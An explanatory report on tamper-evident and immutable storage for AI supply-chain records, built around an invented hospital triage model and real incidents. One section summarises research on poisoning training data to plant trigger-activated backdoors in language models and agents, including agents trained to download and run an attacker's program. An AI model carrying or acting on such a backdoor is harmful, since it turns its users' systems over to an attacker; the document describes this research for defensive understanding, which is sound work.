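# Immutable storage for AI supply-chain records

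## What records does an AI supply chain produce?

An AI supply chain comprises the datasets, code, earlier models, tools and services that developers use to build an AI system, and the parties that supply them. Few organisations make every part themselves. A company may download another company's model, adjust it with data bought from a third, and run it on rented computers. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry association SAFECode, counts scripts, software libraries, pre-trained weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and training hardware among the parts, and notes that their origin can be hard to trace.

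*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) compares the AI supply chain with that of ordinary software. Training data corresponds roughly to some of a program's dependencies, the outside components it needs. Training code corresponds to source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into a working program, and the trained model to the finished program. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can simply read off from a model's weights which data went into them. A buyer who wants to know depends on what the people involved wrote down at the time.

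Immutable storage keeps such records so that nobody can change or delete them unnoticed. An artifact is anything a record can be about, such as a dataset, a set of weights or a training script. Its provenance is where it came from and what people did to it. A reader might suspect that somebody has altered a record since it was written, that its keeper is showing other readers a different version, or that it was false from the start.

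### A hospital's model, step by step

In an invented example, a hospital wants software that sorts incoming referral letters by urgency. A large developer has published a language model on a model hub, a website that hosts models. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. A small firm buys 200,000 anonymised referral letters, each with a doctor's urgency rating, from a data vendor. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case the letters. The firm uploads the result to the hub as version 1.0, and the hospital installs it from there.

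| Step | Record | Contents | Author | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the data | Dataset manifest | Name, size and hash of each file; source; licence; version | Data vendor | The firm; a privacy regulator |
| Writing the training script | Code commit | A snapshot of the code with its author and date | The firm's engineer | Colleagues; an auditor who repeats the training |
| Fine-tuning | Training configuration | Base model, dataset version, training settings, library versions | The firm's engineer | The same auditor; the firm itself, when it retrains |
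| Testing | Evaluation result | Model version, test set, scores | The firm's tester | The hospital; a court, after a misjudged letter |
| Packaging | AI bill of materials (AIBOM) | A list of the system's parts and their origins | The firm | The hospital's security staff |
| Going live | Release approval | Approved version, conditions of use, name of the approver | The hospital's safety officer | A health regulator; an insurer |

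The hospital writes one of these six records and relies on the other five. It may never have dealt with the data vendor, and neither the vendor nor the firm saw how the large developer trained the original model. Real chains often produce more records than these. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also mention security test results, deployment records, vulnerability scans and patch logs in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard. Every update adds more records. Ngo recommends generating an AIBOM after data preparation, at training, at deployment, and whenever the model, its data or its software changes.

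### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestations

A hash, or digest, is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a one-page letter or a 14-gigabyte file of weights into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the letter produces a completely different hash. A matching hash shows that the data is identical to what somebody hashed earlier.

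This works only if nobody can produce other data with the same fingerprint. NIST's *Hash Functions*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out three properties of a sound function:

- Second preimage resistance: given the hash of version 1.0, an intruder cannot feasibly find a different file that shares it.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly prepare two different files with one hash. This matters against a dishonest producer, who could otherwise record one dataset and later present the other.
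- Preimage resistance: nobody can feasibly work back from a randomly chosen hash value to an input that produces it.

NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of collision resistance, so an attacker would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts to find a collision. However, hash functions become less secure over time. NIST disallowed the older SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

Even a sound hash reliably reveals tampering only if the reader has an authentic copy of it. Suppose the firm's page on the hub holds two files, the weights and a small text file with their hash. An intruder who has the firm's password replaces the weights, computes the hash of the replacement and writes it into the text file. This takes little extra effort because computing a hash requires no secret key. The hospital downloads both files and hashes the weights, and the values match. The text file can reveal a broken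 download, but not a replacement by someone who can write to both files. The hospital needs to get the hash from a source that the intruder doesn't control, such as a printed contract, or it needs some proof of who issued the hash.

A digital signature supplies that proof. The firm keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the data. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. The hospital can also show the signature to a court as evidence that the firm cannot easily disown, a property that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly this data.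 It does not prove when they did so, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

The hospital still has to know that the public key belongs to the firm, since an impostor can publish a key under the firm's name. A certificate deals with this. NIST's glossary describes a *certificate* as a set of data that contains the owner's public key and the signature of a certification authority, a trusted party that vouches for the link between key and owner. The certificate proves only that the authority vouched for this link. If the authority made a mistake, or an attacker broke into it, the certificate can be wrong and still pass the check.

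A signature on a file doesn't by itself specify what the signer is claiming. The firm's signature on the weights might mean "we made this" or "we tested this and found it safe", so the signer and reader have to agree beforehand on which it is. An attestation states the claim in writing. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for supply-chain security, describes its parts: a subject, which identifies the artifact, usually by its hash; a predicate, which is the claim about that artifact; and an envelope, which contains the signature of whoever makes the claim. An attestation proves that a particular party made a particular claim about a particular artifact. In this report, "hardware attestation" always means something different, where a chip signs measurements of the software it is running.

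### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project with contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts the claims a producer can attest into three kinds.

An integrity claim ties a model to its hash. In the example, the firm attests that the weights of version 1.0 have a particular SHA-256 value. The hospital can check this itself by hashing its copy of the weights.

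A provenance claim ties a model to the process and inputs that produced it. The firm attests that it made version 1.0 by running a specific code commit on the open-weight model and the vendor's 200,000 letters. The hospital cannot confirm this by inspecting the weights, but it can compare the claim with the vendor's manifest, the training configuration and the commit, provided nobody has altered those records since.

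A generic property claim covers anything else about the model. The firm might attest that version 1.0 recognised 96% of the urgent letters in a test set of 2,000. If the firm shares the test set, the hospital can repeat the test. The Coalition adds this kind of claim because makers of ordinary software usually attest only integrity and provenance, which give too little information about how a model behaves.

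The Coalition asks the hospital to decide whose claims it will accept, then check the signature on each claim before believing its content. If a claim later turns out to be false, the hospital trusts that claimant less. This depends on old claims staying where readers can find them, because a claimant who can replace a false claim with a true one loses no trust.

The Coalition recommends one attestation when training ends and another at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. If the insider swaps the weights, the two attestations will contain different hashes.

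### What an AIBOM contains

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and other parts of an AI system. It builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent list for ordinary programs. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an updated baseline for SBOMs, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

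The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed about fifty fields for AI systems, in seven groups. One group describes the AIBOM itself, including its author, version, timestamp and the author's signature. The other six cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. For the hospital's system, the entries would include the hash of the weights, the name of the base model, the source and licence of the referral letters, and the sensitivity of their data.

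All these fields are voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that no broadly accepted minimum exists yet, and that some of the G7 fields are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They add that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. They propose recording each gap as a "known unknown". The small firm can describe the purchased letters in full, but if the large developer never disclosed what it trained the base model on, the firm would enter "unknown" in that field.

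In a model card, the publisher describes, mostly in prose, what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. The hospital's doctors would read the card before deciding whether to use the model on letters about children, while its security staff would use a program to search the AIBOM when somebody announces a flaw in a software library. The G7 fields include a link to the card, so the hospital can keep the two together.

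Neither document proves that its contents are true. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that nothing stops a publisher from lying on a model card. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose an AIBOM with signatures and hashes for every dataset, script, configuration file and set of weights. This makes later tampering detectable, but they caution that "trusted" in this sense does not necessarily mean "secure". A valid signature also does not show that the signed entry is true.

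### Who might want to alter a record

An intruder comes from outside, typically with a stolen password or access token. The intruder may want to get a tampered model into the hospital, and to hide the change must also alter the manifest and the AIBOM to show the hash of the new weights. Signatures make this much harder, because the intruder needs the private key as well as access to the files.

A malicious employee already has access that an intruder would have to steal. For example, a tester can raise a disappointing score before anyone else reads it, and an engineer may be able to use the signing key as part of their normal work.

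The hosting platform decides what each visitor downloads, so a dishonest or compromised hub could send the hospital one file and everybody else another. Once consumers verify the producer's signature, the risk of a distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated", as the Coalition says. But the hub could still send the hospital an old version with a known fault and a valid signature, or withhold a correction that the firm has published.

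The hardest party to guard against is the producer of the record. Suppose that two years after release the system ranks a child's urgent letter as routine, and the family sues. The original evaluation result recorded that version 1.0 missed a third of the urgent letters about children. The firm can write a new result with a better figure, backdate it, sign it with its genuine key and delete the original. The signature and certificate will both verify. The data vendor may be similarly tempted when a regulator asks whether the patients consented to the sale. Birkholz and colleagues have this situation in mind when they say that makers of authoritative statements should be unable to "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". Keys alone cannot ensure that, so somebody outside the firm must have held the record, or at least its hash, since before the dispute began.

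### Storing an artifact and storing a record about it

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish an artifact from a statement, which they define as any information about an artifact. The two have very different storage needs. The weights in the example take up 14 gigabytes, and the referral letters are sensitive even without names. The evaluation result fits on a page, and a SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. If a statement's content is too large or too sensitive to send to an outside log, the standard lets the issuer sign and register a hash of it instead. The weights can then stay on the hub and the letters on the firm's own server, while only short records and hashes go into immutable storage.

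This arrangement lets the hospital detect a change to the weights but does not preserve them. If the firm deletes version 1.0 before the trial, the court will have an authentic hash but no weights to compare it with. If only the weights are kept, without the records, the court could run the model but could not tell from the file which letters went into it or who approved its use.

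## What does immutability guarantee, and which attacks would it reveal?

People use "immutable" both for storage that blocks deletion and for logs that allow deletion but expose it. The difference matters in a dispute such as the trial over the child's referral letter. The family's lawyer would want to know whether the evaluation figure is the original, whether an earlier result has disappeared, whether the health regulator received the same copy, and whether anyone can still produce the record. A system can do well on some of these points and fail on others.

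### Seven properties behind one word

*Integrity of an entry* means the entry is bit-for-bit identical to what its author wrote. A reader can confirm this with an authentic hash, but only for one entry at a time. If the firm deletes the poor evaluation result and leaves its other records alone, the remaining records all still pass the hash check.

An *append-only history* closes that gap. It is a sequence of entries that people can add to, but nobody can remove, change or reorder the existing entries. The firm could still add a second evaluation with a better figure, but the first would remain earlier in the sequence. Backdating would also be easy to notice, since an entry dated two years ago would appear among entries from last week.

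An append-only rule can rely on *tamper resistance*, which makes a record hard to alter, as a safe does for its contents, or on *tamper evidence*, which means that altering a record leaves proof a checker can find, like a broken foil seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper resistance fails if an administrator can switch off the deletion lock, and tamper evidence only works if someone checks the records.

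*Non-equivocation* means that everyone sees the same history. A log operator who equivocates shows different histories to different people, which is also called a split view. The operator could keep two complete logs, showing the regulator the one with the bad evaluation and the hospital the one without it. Each log would be append-only, and every hash in it would match. Neither reader could detect this alone, so the defences rely on several parties comparing what they have received.

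*Availability* means that readers can get the record when they need it. Hashes don't provide this, and a fire can still destroy a tamper-evident log kept on a single server. *Traceability* means that a reader can follow the records from an artifact back to its sources and forward to whatever people later built from it. Unaltered entries are of little use to a regulator if none of them links a dataset to a model.

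None of these properties makes an entry true. If the firm's tester measured 69% and typed 96%, the log will preserve the false figure.

How much each property helps also depends on the attacker. The table sets the properties against the four adversaries from the hospital example.

| Property | Intruder | Malicious employee | Hosting platform | Producer of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of an entry | Exposes swapped weights if the hospital has an authentic hash | Exposes changes made after somebody hashed the entry | Exposes an altered copy | Exposes a rewritten result only if an outsider holds the old hash |
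| Append-only history | The original entry stays next to the intruder's | The tester's first score stays on record | The platform cannot drop a correction already in the log | The firm can add a better result but cannot remove the bad one |
| Tamper resistance | Strong, unless the intruder steals an administrator's password | Strong against ordinary staff, weak against administrators | Weak, because the platform runs the storage | Weak if the firm runs the storage |
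| Tamper evidence | Exposes the change at the next check | Same, unless the employee also does the checking | Works if readers kept an earlier hash of the log | Works if outsiders kept an earlier hash of the log |
| Non-equivocation | Exposes a false history shown only to the hospital | Same | Exposes a hub that shows one reader a different history | Exposes a firm that gives the regulator and the hospital different logs |
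| Availability | Copies elsewhere survive a deletion | Same | Needs a copy outside the platform | Needs a copy outside the firm |
| Traceability | Helps find every system that uses the swapped weights | Links an entry to the account that wrote it | Helps a reader notice that the hub sent an old version | Reaches only the sources that the firm declared |

Tamper resistance does least against whoever runs the storage, and that is often the platform or the producer.

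### The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises organisations to keep a signed database of where their data came from, with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes". The agencies expect this to make data easier to trace, help identify the source of malicious changes, and help ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

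The agencies want a signature on the original data, and another from each person who later revises it. If an engineer permanently crops an image, the cropped version goes into the database as a new entry with a note of the change. The agencies also say an organisation should verify the database's certificate each time it opens the database for a training run (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

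This would give the organisation an append-only history, a good deal of traceability and some tamper evidence. The aim about a "single entity" is harder to meet. An organisation that holds both the database and the signing key is itself a single entity, and it can rebuild the database with different contents and sign it again. The certificate check would still pass. Someone outside the organisation has to hold a copy of the ledger or a recent hash of it to prevent that, and the recommendation does not mention such a party. The agencies also qualify the word "immutable" by asking for an append-only database "where feasible" and accepting that organisations may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant.

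### A dataset whose images changed after curation

Much of the agencies' advice on outside data responds to an attack that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets contain the web addresses of images instead of the images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from those addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage curators from distributing the images.

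The published list stays the same, but the owner of a website can change the picture at any time. Domain names also expire, and then anybody can buy them and put a new picture behind the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later downloader see different data at the same address. The name resembles the split view that a dishonest log operator creates, but split-view poisoning doesn't require a dishonest operator, because the data itself changes over time.

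"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. The same sum would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, another list of image links. An attacker didn't need to wait for a dataset to age. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images.

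To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and answered every request with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They searched LAION-400M and an older dataset, CC3M, and found no sign that anyone had actually carried out the attack.

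A downloader could have detected a swapped picture only by checking it against a hash recorded at the time of curation. Two older datasets of faces came with such hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, only one of the six checked them. Most of the scripts would therefore have missed tampering that the hashes could reveal. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets gained SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

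An immutable list of image addresses would not have revealed the attack, which replaces the images and leaves the list unchanged. If the list had also included a hash of each image, it would have exposed every replacement, but also many harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, and a mismatched hash doesn't show whether that happened or the image was poisoned. A downloader that rejected every mismatch would have discarded more than 60% of the images still online.

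Hashes also protect only data that was clean when the curator hashed it. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, copying them in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot will keep the false text even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, and they list the snapshots' immutability among the reasons the attack works. Editors revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each snapshot so that it can include trusted moderators' corrections.

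### How little poison an attacker needs

Later experiments showed that a share such as 0.01% can overstate the effort poisoning takes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, partly because it is easy to measure.

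Attackers can also insert their text before anyone computes a hash. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections and found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training language models. They then inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of these pages, ran the copies through the filters that developers use, and estimated a 0.13% chance per page that a comment would reach the training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants to place 250 documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. When a curator then collects and hashes those pages, the hashes match the poisoned text, so every later integrity check passes.

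*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in early training data survives into a finished product. The researchers trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that could carry out tasks on their own by running commands on a computer. The poisoned text trained the models to download and run an attacker's program whenever a certain word appeared in a file path. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued that command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, with 600 million. Some effect remained when only one part in 200,000 of the text was poisoned.

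Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted preferences for one company over another, and larger models kept less of the preference after later training. Whether the danger grows with model size may therefore depend on what the attacker plants.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so an honest evaluation result, stored immutably, would not have revealed the poisoning. Once somebody discovers the poisoned pages, the developer can use an unaltered dataset manifest to check whether those pages went into the training data and which models to withdraw.

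### Old version numbers that led to new code

Code has a similar weakness when people refer to it by name. On GitHub, a website that hosts code, each commit's identifier is a hash of its contents. Developers also attach readable tags, such as "v45", to commits. Changing a commit produces a different identifier, but anyone with write access can normally move a tag to another commit.

On 14 March 2025, an attacker moved all 361 version tags of tj-actions/changed-files to one malicious commit, as Esler reported in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (2025). The tool is a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that developers add to their automated builds. More than 23,000 code repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Builds that used any of those tags then ran the attacker's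 code, which copied passwords and keys from the build machine's memory into the build log. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists private RSA keys, which some developers use to sign their work, among the exposed secrets.

The attacker had got in through another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which ran as part of the tool's own build. The attacker moved a tag there to steal an access token for tj-actions. Unit 42 found that the campaign had begun with a narrower target, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase's open-source project for AI agents.

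The attacker changed only which commit each tag pointed to. All the old commits stayed intact, so checking their hashes would have found nothing. The project's maintainers had little chance of noticing, because the malicious commit carried the name of an automated update service and the project's settings merged it without review. On GitHub's free plan, the audit log does not include tag changes. Researchers at the security company StepSecurity detected the attack the same day, after the tool began to behave suspiciously.

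An append-only record of tags and commits would have shown 361 versions switching to the same commit. A build tool that checked this record could have refused any tag that no longer matched its first entry. Developers can get much of this protection without such a record by "pinning", which means requesting a commit by its identifier instead of its tag. Either measure could also have blocked the theft of the token, which relied on a moved tag in reviewdog/action-setup. Neither would stop an attacker who already has a token from releasing malicious code under a new version number.

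In March 2026, a group of attackers used both methods within a week. On 19 March they moved the tags of the GitHub Action for Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, counted 75 of 76 version tags moved and more than 10,000 build files that referred to the action. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via the Trivy and LiteLLM* (2026) gives the figure as 76 of 77 tags and notes that the release pages showed no visible change. Snyk (2026) traces the attack to credentials stolen in a break-in on 1 March and advises users to pin commits.

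Five days later the same group attacked LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models from many providers. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their code. Kaspersky reported that this time the malicious code appeared in two new versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python package repository PyPI.

A log of tags would have exposed the Trivy attack, as it would have exposed the one on tj-actions. The malicious LiteLLM versions would have been harder to detect because they replaced nothing, so they would have entered an append-only log as ordinary releases. A LiteLLM developer watching the log might have noticed a release that nobody on the team had made. Afterwards, investigators could have used the log to identify exactly which files the attackers had published.

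### Abandoned names on a model hub

An attacker can sometimes take over a model's name without breaking into anything. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) investigates this on Hugging Face, a widely used model hub. A model's name there combines its publisher and its title. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name and upload a different model at the same address.

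Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Unit 42, tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face, and its list of verified models included some whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they could run commands on the part of Google's system that hosted it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without a publisher and blocks their deployment. Names that a stranger could register also appear in the code of thousands of open-source projects.

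In the hospital example, suppose the large developer merges with another company and moves its language model to the new company's account. The hub forwards requests from the old name to the new one, so the small firm's training script keeps working and nobody edits it. The developer then deletes its old account. If a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title, the forwarding stops and the script downloads the stranger's model, with no interruption to alert the firm. If the developer had deleted the account without moving the model first, the script would have failed, and somebody would probably have asked why.

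Nobody has altered a file in this attack, and the hub shows everyone the same model, so checks for integrity and equivocation on the hub would both pass. The firm can protect itself if its AIBOM contains the hash of the original model and its script compares each download with that hash. The hash should cover every file in the model's folder, because models on Hugging Face can include program code as well as weights. An ordinary file on the firm's server would be enough to store the AIBOM, provided the attacker cannot edit it.

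A public append-only log would let people who had never downloaded the original see that two publishers had used the same name, and ask which one the cloud platform had verified. The log could not restore the original model. If the developer had deleted it and nobody had kept a copy, the firm would know that the download was wrong but still be unable to retrain its system.

### A malicious package in a permanent cache

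In February 2025, Kirill Boychenko of Socket described an attack that worked because a copy could not change. In 2021, somebody had published an imitation of BoltDB, a popular database library for the Go programming language. The real library's GitHub address is boltdb/bolt. The imitation, published as boltdb-go/bolt, contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on users' computers.

Go programmers normally download packages through a mirror that Google runs. The mirror stores a copy of a version when somebody first requests it, and keeps serving that copy even if the author later changes the source. This protects users against the method in the tj-actions attack, since moving a tag on GitHub does not change a version that the mirror already holds. The imitator exploited the same feature by moving the tag on GitHub to clean code after the mirror had stored the malicious version.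 Anyone who reviewed the source on GitHub then found nothing wrong, while the mirror kept delivering the backdoor for more than three years.

The mirror's copy was never altered, and everyone who used the mirror received the same one. A reviewer could have noticed the deception by reading that copy instead of the page on GitHub. Hashing the GitHub code would also have exposed it, because the hash would not have matched that version's entry in Go's public log of package hashes. The mismatch would have proved that the two copies differed, but not which one was malicious.

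A mirror that followed every change on GitHub would have stopped delivering the backdoor as soon as the attacker cleaned the source, but it would also have let the attacker destroy the evidence. Because the copy was permanent, Boychenko could still examine the malicious code years later. However, an operator can stop serving a malicious package to users and still keep its hash, along with a restricted copy for investigators.

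## How does a tamper-evident log work?

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Suppose the small firm in the hospital example keeps its own log of the records about its referral software. The log has eight entries, numbered from 0:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| 0 | Dataset manifest for the 200,000 letters |
| 1 | Training configuration of version 1.0 |
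| 2 | Evaluation result of version 1.0, which missed a third of the urgent letters about children |
| 3 | AIBOM of version 1.0 |
| 4 | The hospital's release approval |
| 5 | Correction to the dataset manifest |
| 6 | Training configuration of version 1.1 |
| 7 | Evaluation result of version 1.1 |

To build the chain, the firm hashes a fixed starting value together with entry 0. It then hashes the result together with entry 1, and so on. If X<sub>i</sub> is entry number i, H is the hash function and || means "joined to", each chain value is

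C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> || X<sub>i</sub>)

The last value, C<sub>7</sub>, depends on every character of all eight records. If somebody edits record 2, C<sub>2</sub> and every value after it change.

The idea goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). The paper describes a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. Customers send a document's hash to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed certificate containing the time, the hash and details of the previous customer's request. The service also tells each customer who came next. Anyone who doubts a document's date can ask the next customer for their certificate, check that it contains the document's hash, and then continue along the chain.

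The service cannot easily backdate a document, because other customers already hold the certificates issued after the false date. It also cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include requests that have not arrived yet. According to Haber and Stornetta, a dishonest service could cheat only by inventing a whole chain of certificates, "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

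They also saw a use for the scheme in legal disputes. A company handles many documents, and a few later turn out to be incriminating. If the company time-stamps every document when it creates it, it is too late to tamper once anybody knows which ones matter. The firm's evaluation result is such a document, since nobody knew on the day of the test that a family would sue.

### What a chain cannot do cheaply

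The firm can change entry 2, recompute C<sub>2</sub> to C<sub>7</sub> in a fraction of a second and sign the new values with its own key. Every link in the new chain is then correct. As with the signed database that the NSA and its partners recommend, the change is discovered only if someone outside the firm kept one of the original values C<sub>2</sub> to C<sub>7</sub> and compares it with the new chain.

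Checking a chain also takes time proportional to its length. To confirm that entry 2 is in the chain, a hospital that holds C<sub>7</sub> needs C<sub>1</sub>, entry 2 and all five later entries, and must compute six hashes. That is trivial for eight entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log of 80 million events, where proving that a randomly chosen event is in the chain takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. The paper's own design arranges the hashes in a tree and needs about 3 KB for the same proof.

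"Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging" concludes that hash chains are practical only for logs with few events, or where every auditor already receives all of them. They would suit a small firm's private log, but not a public log of every model on a large hub, where most users care about only a handful of entries.

### The DigiNotar break-in

The tree became widely used after a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, one of the companies that vouch for the public keys of websites. *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, dates the intruder's entry into the network to 17 June 2011 and the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed one for google.com, which somebody used for weeks to intercept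 the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. That certificate became publicly known on 28 August.

DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. The investigators therefore could not treat the absence of a suspicious entry as a sign that nothing had happened. They identified 531 fraudulent certificates and could not rule out others, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September.

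Browsers trusted several hundred certificate authorities at the time, and any of them could issue a certificate for any website. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* explains why Google looked for a remedy that did not simply add another party to trust. One alternative was to have "notaries" scan the web and report whether they had seen a certificate before. However, a website that had just renewed its certificate would look suspicious, and the browser would have to wait for the notary's answer.

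Google proposed a system called Certificate Transparency, which would record every certificate in public append-only logs. Browsers would refuse certificates that were not logged, and website owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested. An authority could still issue a false certificate, but browsers would not accept it unless it was logged publicly. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes an early success. On 14 September 2015, an authority belonging to Symantec issued certificates for two Google subdomains without a request from Google. Google's staff found them within three days, whereas the DigiNotar certificate had been in use for weeks.

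Browsers and website owners cannot all download every certificate and recompute a chain, so the logs needed a structure that let each browser or owner check a few entries with little downloading or computation.

### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, commits to every entry below it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define two kinds of hash:

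- leaf = H(0x00 || data)
- node = H(0x01 || left || right)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. Each entry has a leaf, and each node combines the two hashes directly below it. Rekor, a public log for signatures on software and models, uses the same construction. For the firm's eight entries the tree looks like this, with "4-5" standing for the node over entries 4 and 5:

```
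                        root
                 /                \
             0-3                    4-7
           /     \                /     \
        0-1       2-3          4-5       6-7
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      0     1   2     3      4     5   6     7
```

The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. The first k entries go on the left, where k is the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the rest go on the right. Each part is then split the same way. When the firm's log had six entries, the first four were on the left and the last two on the right, so its root was H(0x01 || 0-3 || 4-5). Once a block such as 0-3 is full, adding more entries to the log does not change the block's hash.

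The prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a record as a node. With SHA-256, the two hashes under a node total 64 bytes. Suppose a log used no prefixes, and the firm wrote a flattering test report that it wanted to keep hidden for now. It could hash the report, append another hash to the result and register those 64 bytes as an entry. Readers of the log would see a meaningless string. Later the firm could present the string as a node with the report beneath it, and the hashes would correctly link the report to the root. The report would appear to have been an entry all along, although nobody could have found it among the entries.

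The prefixes prevent this. The log hashed the string as a record, with the prefix 0x00, but anyone checking the firm's false proof would hash it as a node, with the prefix 0x01, and get a different result. Laurie and colleagues require different prefixes because without them the tree would lack second preimage resistance, meaning that somebody could find different contents that produce an existing root.

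Bitcoin also uses Merkle trees, to list the transactions in each block, but its designers left the prefixes out. *Consensus Cleanup*, a proposal to change Bitcoin's rules, warns that software can read a transaction of exactly 64 bytes as a node, which lets an attacker fake inclusion proofs. A developer in *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival*, an online discussion of the proposal, called this a design flaw in the tree.

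### Proving that entry 7 is in the log

The hospital has the evaluation result of version 1.1 and the current root, and wants to know whether the result is in the log. The firm sends an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that an entry is under a given root. For entry 7 it contains three hashes: leaf 6, the node over 4-5 and the node over 0-3. The hospital's software computes the rest:

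```
leaf 7  =  H(0x00 || entry 7)
6-7     =  H(0x01 || leaf 6 || leaf 7)
4-7     =  H(0x01 || 4-5    || 6-7)
root    =  H(0x01 || 0-3    || 4-7)
```

If the result equals the root the hospital already has, entry 7 is in the log exactly as the hospital received it. The firm cannot feasibly find three other hashes that lead from a different record to the same root.

The software must also place each hash on the correct side, which is determined by the entry's number and the size of the log. Entry 7 is the last one, so all three hashes from the firm go on the left. For entry 2, the proof would consist of leaf 3 on the right, then 0-1 on the left, then 4-7 on the right.

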